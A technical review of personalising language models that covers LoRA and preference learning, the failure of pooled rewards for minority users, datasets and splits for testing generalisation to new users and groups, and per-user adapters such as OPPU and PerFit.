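# Training language models on individual users' preferences, and whether it works for new user groups

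## What it means to train a user's preferences into a model

Personalising a language model means fitting its answers to the person who asks. A language model is a network of numerical parameters, called weights, that continues a piece of input text, called the prompt. Developers can personalise it through the prompt or the weights. In-context personalisation adds a user's profile, history or examples to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Parametric personalisation changes the weights or adds new ones. A parametric system learns from the people in its training data, and much of its practical value depends on whether it also works for people outside that data.

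Suppose Marta and Joel both ask a chatbot why some years have a leap day. Marta wants two sentences, and Joel wants the arithmetic step by step. A developer can save a note that Marta "prefers short answers" and insert it ahead of her question. The developer can also train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, on Marta's user history (her past texts, ratings or choices) and load it whenever she logs in. A third option is to fit a scoring function, called a personal reward, to the choices Marta has made between answers, and train the model to write answers that score well on it. In *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) similarly divide the field into work on the input, the model and the training objective. The categories overlap in practice, since a developer can store the result of training on a personal reward in an adapter.

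### Finetuning and LoRA

Finetuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of texts. For each text, it adjusts the weights so that the model assigns that text a higher probability. If the examples are long explanations that Joel liked, the model becomes more likely to give long explanations by default. The drawback is that finetuning produces a second model as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and fills about 350 gigabytes. A hundred finetuned copies of it would fill about 35 terabytes.

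Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a correction to them. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, which turns an input vector x into the output Wx. LoRA adds two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that the output becomes

h = Wx + BAx

The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can move the output, is at most r. This restriction leaves far fewer numbers to train. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, A and B together hold 98,304, roughly 1,500 times fewer. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original, and any difference between them comes from training on the data. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the matrices in each attention layer,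 which cut the file for each adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models fit in about 354 gigabytes because they all share one base model.

Hu and colleagues conjectured that a low-rank correction is enough because the weight changes finetuning needs are themselves of low rank. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, tested when this holds, using ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA matched full finetuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it matched full finetuning even at rank 1, because this kind of training supplies little information for the adapter to store. One such run, with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, supplies some 320,000 bits of feedback, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter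 model has about 3 million parameters.

A few hundred choices between two answers carry at most a few hundred bits, so a personal adapter is unlikely to run out of storage and more likely to be limited by a shortage of data. However, the experiments tested instruction-following and reasoning, not personal taste. LoRA and full fine-tuning also may not be interchangeable. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure, and two models with equal scores on the training task may still behave differently on other tasks.

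### Learning from comparisons

Finetuning of this kind needs examples of good answers, but people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual process. Developers first finetune a model on high-quality examples. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one, which gives a preference pair. The developers use many such pairs to train a reward model to score answers as people would. The reward model is often the language model itself with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

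The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices. For a prompt x, answers y₁ and y₂ and a reward r, it sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

The predicted probability that a user chooses one response over another depends only on the first response's reward minus the second's. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

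In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the model that writes the answers, to maximise

average reward − β × (distance between the policy and the model it started from)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and discourages it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

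Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer against that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

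These formulas have no term for the user who made the choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this the assumption of preference uniformity, meaning that every user is equally likely to prefer y₁. A personalised reward model drops this assumption and scores an answer as r(x, y, u), where u is the user.

### One reward for people who disagree

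Li and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to pooled choices reproduces each answer's share of the votes. Suppose 60 out of 100 people always prefer a short answer and the other 40 always prefer a long one. The fitted probability of preferring the short answer is 0.6. The true probability is 1 for people who prefer the short answer and 0 for the rest, so the estimate is off by 0.4 for the larger group and 0.6 for the smaller one. The smaller group always gets the worse fit, and its error grows as the majority grows.

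Training then magnifies the imbalance. A 60–40 split of opinion in favor of the short answer corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving that answer by exp(gap/β). If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy gives the short one about 98% of the time.

The outcome in that case mostly suits the majority. Adding a third answer, of medium length, is enough to produce an outcome that neither camp would have picked. Suppose the camps are now equal in size and their members choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the rewards below. The last column gives the reward that best fits everybody's choices together, with the short answer set to zero.

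| Answer | Short-answer camp | Long-answer camp | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Long | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Users who prefer short answers pick short over medium 73% of the time, and users who prefer long answers do so 12% of the time. If the two groups are the same size, the pooled rate is about 43%, so medium beats short, and by symmetry it also beats long. A policy that maximises the pooled reward therefore gives everyone the medium answer, which is neither group's favourite. Medium still wins if 60% of users prefer short answers. At 70%, short wins, and users who prefer long answers get the answer they like least.

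The medium answer is a decent compromise if the developer can ship only one, since every user loses just one point compared with their favourite. But the compromise is necessary only because the reward does not depend on the user. The loss is also invisible in the pooled scores, where short and long tie at zero, as they would if every user were indifferent between them.

### The argument against aggregated preferences

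In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) builds a general case on conflicts like these. Gârbacea calls the result of aggregation "preference mediocrity" and compares it to a single shoe size for all humans. Part of the argument draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem from social choice theory, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not formally carry over, since RLHF fits continuous rewards and the theorem concerns rankings, and concludes only that no method of aggregation is neutral between values. This weaker conclusion is enough for the argument, and the lemmas of Li and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF aggregates by majority vote among whoever labelled the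 data.

A few thousand annotators supply preferences for models that billions of people use. Most of these annotators are English-speaking, Western and educated, so they don't represent users as a whole. The mismatches also add up, so a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

The gain from personalisation could be large, even though hundreds of millions of people use the pooled models and seem satisfied. Gârbacea argues that these users have never seen the alternative, and that average satisfaction hides the people whose preferences lose out to the majority's. Only a comparison with working personalised systems can show whether the gain is large.

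Another objection is that preferences shift too much with mood, urgency and framing to train on. Gârbacea responds by separating fairly stable preferences, such as communication style and level of expertise, from ones that should vary with the situation. This is sensible, but it narrows the claim, because weights that change slowly will miss a good deal of what people want from an answer on a given day.

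Critics also worry that a model which behaves differently for each user is hard to audit or hold to a common standard. To address this, Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and format may vary freely, value-laden subjects need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety-critical information stay the same for everyone. Li and colleagues draw a similar line when they accept the uniformity assumption for factuality and safety. This line is harder to apply in an actual answer, where a caveat that Marta regards as padding may be the safety information.

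### Prompt or weights

A user's preferences can also be kept in the prompt. Liu and colleagues say that prompting takes little computation and adapts quickly. But prompt space is limited, so a long history must be summarised, which loses detail, or searched, which may retrieve the wrong parts. Gârbacea adds that prompts steer surface behaviour but do not easily change how a model reasons, and recommends using prompts for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes models that emulate a single user's personality and values, arguing that prompting a frozen model will never be enough for this. Gwern rates the essay's thesis as no more than "possible".

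These arguments are based on design, not measurements, and one is getting weaker because longer context windows leave room for much richer notes, as Gârbacea acknowledges. Users can also read notes and delete mistakes, which nobody can do with the entries of A and B.

The main products have so far relied on notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began saving memories in April 2024, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and writes notes without being asked. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported that a much improved version launched on 4 June 2026. ChatGPT uses the notes as context in later conversations, and users can review and correct a summary of them.

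In an OpenAI demonstration, ChatGPT is asked to plan a few free days in Singapore. Without memory it suggests the skyline, Chinatown and perhaps a beach, while with memory it plans the trip around wildlife photography and warns the user, who sleeps badly without strong air conditioning, to check the hotel. The memory process also changes "going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip is over, a correction that would require retraining if the fact were stored in an adapter.

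Hornstein reported in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, also takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. The start-up, First Person Labs, was then seven months old and aims to make models more personal than such assistants. It could do this with better notes or by training the model's weights on each user's preferences.

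The two routes differ most for new users. A note works as soon as a new user states a preference, but an adapter needs a history, which a new user doesn't have. For example, the system that Li and colleagues built learns a separate vector of numbers for each user in the training data and one generic vector for everyone else. A new user who doesn't describe their tastes gets the generic vector, so the answer isn't personalized. To do better, a system has to infer what the new user wants from what it learned about other people, perhaps with the help of a few early choices. This seems more feasible for a user who resembles those people than for one from a country or community that none of them came from.

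## Before training: measuring disagreement and choosing whom to hold out

Personalisation can only help if people want different answers to the same question and those preferences last. A developer can check this before training if several people have judged the same pairs of answers. The developer also has to choose whom to hold out, meaning whose data to use only for testing.

### Measuring disagreement

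Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measure disagreement between users by the share of answer pairs on which anyone dissents and the share on which at least 30% of users dissent from the majority. They also calculate each user's majority-vote accuracy, which is how often the majority's choice matches the user's. If this is low, a pooled model will serve that user badly.

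Consistency within a user is how reliably a person makes the same choice again. It sets a ceiling on how accurately a model can predict that person's choices, because random choices can't be predicted. The floor is the accuracy of a single reward model trained on everyone's choices. Dong and colleagues call the gap between the two the room for personalisation.

They applied these measures to three datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with two summaries each, which human annotators compared. Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had made the most comparisons. The users in P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM are synthetic. The last two rows of the table give the accuracy of reward models trained on the largest samples. The personalised model, by Li and colleagues, learns a vector for each user.

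| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 5 human | 8 simulated |
| Pairs on which anyone dissents | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% dissent | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Majority-vote accuracy, lowest to highest user | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Consistency within a user | Perfect by construction | Unknown | Perfect by construction |
| Accuracy of the pooled reward model | 49% | 64% | 74% |
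| Accuracy of the personalised reward model | 86% | 68% | 88% |

TL;DR has five annotators, so 30% of them means at least two people. One annotator therefore dissents on 22% of pairs and two dissent on 27%, which means the majority vote matches the average annotator about 85% of the time. In Personal-LLM, most pairs have one or two dissenters out of eight, but one simulated user sides with the majority 33% of the time. Disagreement in P-SOUPS is extreme by design, because the answers were generated to suit opposite preferences in expertise, informativeness and style.

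Personalisation added 37 percentage points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues conclude that the gain is larger where there is more room for personalisation. That is plausible, but it rests on only three datasets, and the only one with human users shows the smallest gain. The pooled model's 64% on TL;DR is well below the 85% that a majority vote would reach, so much of its error comes from mispredicting what most annotators like. Dong and colleagues used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small model from 2023, and a stronger model could reduce that error without personalisation.

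The simulated users of Personal-LLM come from Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, who took ten existing reward models and defined each user as a weighted average of them:

user's score = w₁ × (score from model 1) + … + w₁₀ × (score from model 10)

Drawing new weights creates a new user, so a developer can create thousands with almost no effort. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users closely resemble people. They are also easier to generalise to than real people, because every new user is a different mixture of the same components. This matters for Dong and colleagues' tests on new users, which use the same dataset.

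### Separating taste from noise

Some of the disagreement in any dataset of human judgements is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences to choices with no preference behind them. To tell these apart, researchers need to ask people the same question twice, which they rarely do. Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgements for TL;DR, so they could only suggest that human consistency is probably below 90%.

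In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better.

An agreement rate of 0.68 implies a rough ceiling on prediction accuracy. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p on each occasion, two of their choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so a system that always predicted each person's usual favourite would be right on only about 80% of single votes.

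Noise on this scale can also look like differences in taste. Five people with identical tastes, each picking the shared favourite 80% of the time, would fail to agree unanimously on 67% of pairs (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵), compared with 49% in TL;DR. Ten people judging a different kind of text are a weak basis for comparison, but the disagreement in TL;DR could be largely noise, which would explain why personalisation helped so little there.

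The same doubt applies to a more striking result from Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026). In *Personalized Benchmarking*, they used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two language models. They ranked the models separately for each of 115 users with at least 25 votes, and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo, a rating system from chess. They take this as strong evidence that overall rankings fail most users.

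However, the average user in this sample had asked 59 questions, so each of the 20 models came up only about six times. With so few votes, even users with identical tastes would get different rankings. Gârbacea and colleagues test whether the correlations differ from zero, but not whether they are lower than they would be for users with identical tastes. The two methods also give very different results on the same votes, which is another sign that the rankings are unstable.

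### What knowing the user is worth

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fit one statistical model to 115,396 votes from the same website, now called Arena, instead of ranking language models for each user. In the statistical model, how much a user likes an answer depends on its accuracy, its style and the language model that wrote it, with weights that vary between users. The weight for tables has a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.78, so 42% of users would rather not have a table, even though the average user likes one. Similarly, 46% dislike emoji, but only 9% prefer shorter answers.

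They then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from these estimates, and collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts. The baseline always uses the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. For each prompt, picking the answer that best suits the average user beats this baseline 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. Picking based on full knowledge of the individual's tastes wins 65% of the time, and picking based on tastes learned from 40 earlier choices wins 60%.

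Part of this gain comes from having ten answers to choose from. When all ten came from Gemini, picking the best one for a known user still won 61% of the time. Generating ten answers to serve one takes a lot of compute. Choosing a single model for each user in advance, based on 40 past choices, avoids this but won only 53% of the time.

Putting users' preferences in the prompt worked about as well as choosing among ten models. For 100 of the simulated users, Fradkin and colleagues wrote the strongest preferences as at most four plain instructions, such as a request for tables or concise answers, and gave them to Gemini. Those answers won 68% of the time, against 65% for the ten-model method on the same prompts. The ranking depends on how much users value links, which accounted for 42% of the gain from the instructions. If links were worth nothing, the instructions would win 61% of the time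 and the ten-model method 64%. A trained adapter therefore has to beat a prompt with a few added instructions, which is much harder than beating an unpersonalised model.

All these win rates are predictions, since nobody voted on the new answers. Arena also seldom links multiple votes to the same person, so Fradkin and colleagues cannot tell whether people disagree with each other or change their own minds. The votes could look the same if everyone liked tables on some days and disliked them on others, and then a stored profile would be useless.

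Results from real readers are less encouraging. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written using notes about the participant and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with notes 39% of the time and the one without 42%, and rated the rest about equal. With instructions to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. The notes mixed personal facts with preferences, so the study doesn't directly test style instructions, but it shows that giving a model notes about a user can lead to answers the user likes less.

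### Four tests of generalisation

Researchers use the word "generalises" for at least four different achievements, which become harder roughly in this order:

1. A new question from a known user. The system trained on Marta's choices up to May, and has to predict her choices in June.
2. A new user with some history. Joel contributed nothing to training, but people from the same population did, and the system sees some of his choices before the test.
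3. A new group with some history. Nobody from Joel's country contributed to training, but the system again sees some of his choices.
4. A new group known only by a description. The system has a phrase such as "a retired teacher in Portugal" and no choices at all.

The order can fail, because a new country whose people share the training users' tastes may be easier than a new user with unusual tastes. For this reason, *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) reports a separate test on the users least like those in training.

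Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, rank tests of generalisation by how much the right answer depends on the individual. In their experiments on film and music recommendations, the weakest test is prediction from demographics alone and the strongest is prediction from a person's history alone. The four tests above are ordered instead by how far the test person is from the training data, which matters more for someone deciding whether to launch a system in a new country.

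### Splitting one dataset four ways

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 users, with 100 in each of ten countries. Each user has judged 60 answer pairs on known dates. The pairs come from a shared pool of 3,000, so 20 users have judged each one.

| Test | Training data | What the system sees of each test user | Choices to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question, known user | Everyone's first 48 choices | The same 48 choices | Everyone's last 12 choices |
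| New user with history | All choices by 80 people from each country | 48 choices | The other 12 choices by 10 more people from each country |
| New group with history | All choices by everyone in eight countries | 48 choices | The other 12 choices by everyone in a ninth country |
| New group, description only | All choices by everyone in the same eight countries | A description | The same 12 choices by everyone in the ninth country |

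In every split except the known-user test, this leaves 100 people for tuning settings such as an adapter's rank. These three splits each have 800 training users and 100 test users, so a smaller training set can't explain a drop in accuracy from one to another. The two group tests also use the same 12 choices, so the difference between their scores measures how much a user's history adds.

Leakage occurs when information about the test choices reaches the system before the test. With known users, the usual mistake is to split choices at random instead of by date. Two votes that Marta cast minutes apart on the same subject can then be split between the training and test sets. A note that summarises all 60 of her choices also leaks information about the test choices, even if the training data contains only 48.

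About 16 of the 20 people who judged each pair are in the training set, so a system can score well on a new user like Joel by memorizing which answer most of them preferred, without learning anything about him. To prevent this, the developer can reserve some pairs for testing only. Comparing the system with a pooled model trained on the same data will also show how much of its score comes from personalization.

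Tuning on the test users is another form of leakage. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' Elo ratings of models from the users' topics and writing style. On 18 held-out users, their error was 35% lower than that of a guess based on the average. But they chose the design of their neural network by its error on the same 18 users, so the figure is probably too favourable.

Membership of a new group can be hard to define. For example, someone who grew up in the held-out country may live in one of the other eight. A description of the group can also leak test results if its author has seen the test choices and writes something like "people here prefer short answers". The underlying language model was probably trained on a good deal of text about every country, so the group is new only to the personalisation data. Testing 100 people from one held-out country still covers only one new group,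 so the developer should repeat the test with each country held out in turn.

Two recent papers split their data carefully. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) uses 40 people for training, 30 for tuning and 200 for testing, and keeps each person's history separate from the items to predict. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* splits by participant and derives new scoring criteria from the training participants in each round, so test users cannot influence them.

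Test users can be unrepresentative even when the split is clean. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) tests new users but selects those with the longest histories. On three tasks, they average between about 260 and 1,290 records each. Success with them would be weak evidence that the method works for someone who has made ten choices.

### What the main datasets allow

LaMP (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) has seven tasks based on people's past texts and labels. In one, the system predicts the rating a reviewer gave a product, and in another it writes a headline in a journalist's style. LaMP offers one split by user and another by time. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) uses both, and for the user split it trains on 100 users and tests on 50 others. The time split tests known users, so readers need to check which split a LaMP score comes from. *Beyond Isolated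 Behaviors* (2026), for instance, uses the time split and reports results on the validation sets because the organisers withhold the test sets.

TL;DR suits tests on known users. It identifies annotators only by number, so a developer can't group them by traits, and a selection of five people is too small for a serious test on new users.

PRISM is the closest match to personalised chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Each person also described their background, values and wishes for AI behaviour, so all four tests can be run on PRISM. But each person's history is short, at five or six conversations. The British and American samples include at least 600 of the participants, so the other 33 national studies have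 fewer than 30 each on average.

PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts. This makes the conversations realistic, but two people seldom judge the same answers, so a developer cannot use Dong and colleagues' method of counting disagreements directly. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, so the data contain little evidence about whether people like long answers.

Opinion surveys have many more people per group. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA (*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, 2023) from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, each with about 100 questions and thousands of respondents. It covers 60 demographic groups and supports all four tests within the United States. The groups overlap, which gives held-out people's answers another way to leak into training, through other groups' averages. A developer who holds out people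 on low incomes must also remove them from the averages for every age, religion and party. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, uses similar questions with national samples in dozens of countries, so a developer can hold out whole countries or regions.

| Dataset | New question, known user | New user with history | New group with history | New group, description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
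| LaMP | Yes | Yes | No group labels | No |
| TL;DR | Yes | Too few people in Dong and colleagues' selection | No group labels | No |
| PRISM | Yes, with short histories | Yes | Yes, with small groups | Yes |
| OpinionQA | Yes | Yes | Within the US | Within the US |
| World Values Survey | Yes | Yes | Yes, across countries | Yes, across countries |

The two surveys are the best sources for tests on new groups, but they record answers to multiple-choice opinion questions. A model that correctly predicts how Portuguese teachers answer a question about religion may still fail to predict what kind of chatbot answer they would like.

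## Training a separate adapter for each user

The most direct way to train personal preferences into a model is to give each user a separate adapter. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard version, One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

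### How OPPU works

Suppose Marta has tagged 50 films, choosing one of 15 tags for each. Her history can teach a model both what the task is and how she in particular does it. OPPU trains these separately:

1. Adapt the base model to the task. The developer trains one LoRA adapter on the records of many other users, so that the model learns to answer with a tag and learns which tags people usually choose.
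2. Merge. The developer adds this adapter to the original weights, W_task = W + BA, which gives an ordinary model that is the same for everyone.
3. Fit a private adapter. The developer freezes W_task and trains a new adapter on Marta's history alone.
4. Retrieve, if wanted. A search adds Marta's most relevant past records to the prompt. During training, it covers only records older than the one the model has to predict, so the answer cannot leak.

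*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) still begins with the first two steps. In the third, the private adapter for user u minimises

loss(u) = − Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; W_task + B_u A_u)

where xᵢ is a past input, such as a film description, and yᵢ is what the user did with it. A record adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives the user's actual tag a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gives 90%. Some histories have no such pairs. For rewriting tweets in a user's style, for instance, the history is just old tweets, and the adapter learns to predict their next word.

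Training a separate adapter for each user requires examples of outputs that the user wrote or approved. Film tags and headlines provide such examples, but a chatbot user's history consists largely of questions, with few answers that the user wrote or approved.

### The original results

Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on seven LaMP tasks with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each task, they chose up to about 100 users with the longest histories as test users and trained the shared model on everyone else. The test questions came from each test user's latest records. These users were new to the shared model, but each private adapter had trained on its user's earlier records, an average of 56 to 960 depending on the task.

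The table shows accuracy for the first three tasks and average error in stars for product ratings. The last three rows show ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the generated text shares with the user's own text.

| Task | Test questions | No personalisation | Four retrieved records | Private adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tagging | 3,302 | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| News categories | 6,033 | 78.7% | 83.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
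| Choosing a citation | 123 | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Product ratings (lower is better) | 112 | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| News headlines | 6,275 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paper titles | 107 | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweets | 109 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

The private adapter beats the unpersonalised model on every task, but four of the tasks have only about one question per user. On product ratings, the adapter reduces the total error over 112 reviews from 25 stars to 20. On the three tasks with thousands of questions, the adapter does worse than giving the model four records retrieved from the user's history. Using the adapter with those records improves on the records alone by 2.3 percentage points on film tagging, 0.6 on news categories and almost nothing on headlines. Searching the user's history therefore provides most of the adapter's benefit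 on these three tasks.

Adapters had an advantage over retrieval when the user's history contained nothing similar to the question. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 100 least similar records for each user. On the paper-title task, retrieving one record scored 0.475, no better than the unpersonalised model, while the adapter alone scored 0.493.

### Which kind of adapter

LoRA is one of several ways to add trained parameters. *PEFT-U* (Clarke, Heng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing these methods on questions where people disagree. It uses existing datasets on hate speech, emotion and humour, and treats each annotator as a user instead of keeping only the majority's label. It includes only tasks where Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly, is at most 0.5. The benchmark has 13 tasks and more than 15,000 users.

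On Google's Flan-T5 model, bottleneck adapters, which insert a small extra network into each layer, averaged 64.4% accuracy. LoRA averaged 59.5%, and a prompt with three of the user's past labels scored 47.9%. But the bottleneck adapters had 3.5 million parameters and LoRA had 880,000. When Clarke and colleagues gave both 111,000 parameters on one task with 20 users, LoRA scored 66.2% and the bottleneck adapters 64.2%. The larger number of parameters therefore explains at least part of the bottleneck adapters' lead.

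PEFT-U is weaker evidence that the adapters learned anything specific to each user. It compares them with prompting but not with a single model trained on everyone's labels, so it can't separate the gain from learning the task from the gain from learning the user. On one emotion dataset, accuracy rose from 27% with prompting to 84% with adapters, and an increase that large probably comes mostly from learning how the labels work.

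### Shifting representations instead of weights

*PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for something smaller to store. It started from the model's hidden representation, the list of 4,096 numbers that Llama 2 passes from one layer to the next for each piece of text. For each user, it compared the average representation of the user's questions with and without personal records in the prompt. Adding the records moved the representation in largely the same direction for all users, with individual variation. Adding random text of the same length moved it much less.

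PerFit trains such shifts directly. It replaces a representation x with

x + Rᵀ(Vx + b − Rx)

The r rows of R define r directions. Rx gives the current position of x along those directions, and Vx + b gives its learned target position. The term in brackets is the difference between the two positions, and Rᵀ converts it back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The formula therefore changes x only along the r directions. PerFit applies it twice, first with collective parameters learned from many users and then with parameters fitted to one user.

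PerFit beat OPPU without retrieval on film tagging (63.0% to 60.0%) and headlines (0.207 to 0.191). The two tied on product ratings, and OPPU did better on tweets. PerFit's film tagging score was less than a percentage point above the 62.2% that Tan and colleagues got by retrieving four records, without any personal parameters.

The collective part plays much the same role as OPPU's task adapter. Alone, it scored 46.6% on film tagging, close to the unpersonalised model's 47.8%. It also depends on the task it was trained on. When Liu and colleagues trained it on news categories and then fitted the personal part to film tagging, accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 63.6% when they trained both parts on film tagging.

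PerFit works better than OPPU when few people contribute to the shared stage. With ten such users, accuracy on film tagging fell to 16.8% for OPPU and 53.5% for PerFit. This matters for a developer entering a new market, where the first users have to supply the data for the shared stage as well as for their own adapters.

### Storage and training

OPPU's default adapter has rank 8 and changes two matrices, query and value, in each attention layer of Llama 2. Each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, and there are 32 layers:

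8 × (4,096 + 4,096) × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304 parameters

This matches Tan and colleagues' list of settings and the 4.19 million that *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* reports for OPPU. (Tan and colleagues put LoRA's share of the model at 0.01% and that of a smaller method, (IA)³, at 0.06%. They seem to have swapped the two, as 4.19 million is about 0.06% of Llama 2's 6.7 billion parameters.)

At two bytes per parameter, an adapter takes 8.4 megabytes, so a million users need 8.4 terabytes. PerFit's personal part for film tagging has about 65,500 parameters, so it takes 131 kilobytes per user, or 131 gigabytes for a million users. For news categories, PerFit reduces storage only about fivefold compared with OPPU.

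Storage is not the main obstacle, since 8.4 terabytes fits on one large hard disk. Loading the right adapter for each request also adds a delay. In *User-Specific Dialogue Generation*, Otsuka, Matsuo and colleagues (2024) measured 0.55 seconds to load a private LoRA adapter and answer, compared with 0.24 seconds for one shared model and 2.7 seconds for a full private copy of the model. Their model was small, with 222 million parameters.

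Training a separate adapter for each user takes more computing time as the number of users grows. Tan and colleagues took between 12 minutes and 12 hours to train 100 adapters on a server with three graphics processors, or roughly 7 seconds to 7 minutes each. At that rate, training adapters for a million users would occupy the server for between 83 days and almost 14 years. The developer must also retrain the adapters as users' histories grow. Replacing the base model requires retraining too, because each adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights.

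One alternative is to train adapters on users' own devices, which keeps their data private. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro. Training on a history of 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a battery charge, and a history of 987 reviews drained a full battery before training finished. Film-tagging histories are much shorter and took a median of three minutes. The accuracy of adapters trained on the phone was within a point of those trained on a server.

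### How private adapters fail

The most common problem is that users have short histories. Geyko and colleagues repeated OPPU's film-tagging test with their smaller model, and the private adapters raised accuracy by 12.7 points, from 36.1% to 48.8%. However, this gain is averaged over questions, so users with many questions dominate it. The average gain per user was only 3.0 points.

The experiment run on the phone used the 100 users with the longest histories in the dataset, though their median was only 36 records. These users gained 2.7 points on average. The eight with at least 100 records gained an average of 17 points, while the other 92 gained about 1.5. On the other six tasks, private adapters made little difference, and scores fell slightly on two of them.

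An average gain can also hide users for whom a private adapter works worse. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), private adapters of rank 4 scored higher on ROUGE-1 than a single shared adapter for 60% of users, and private adapters of rank 32 did so for 56%.

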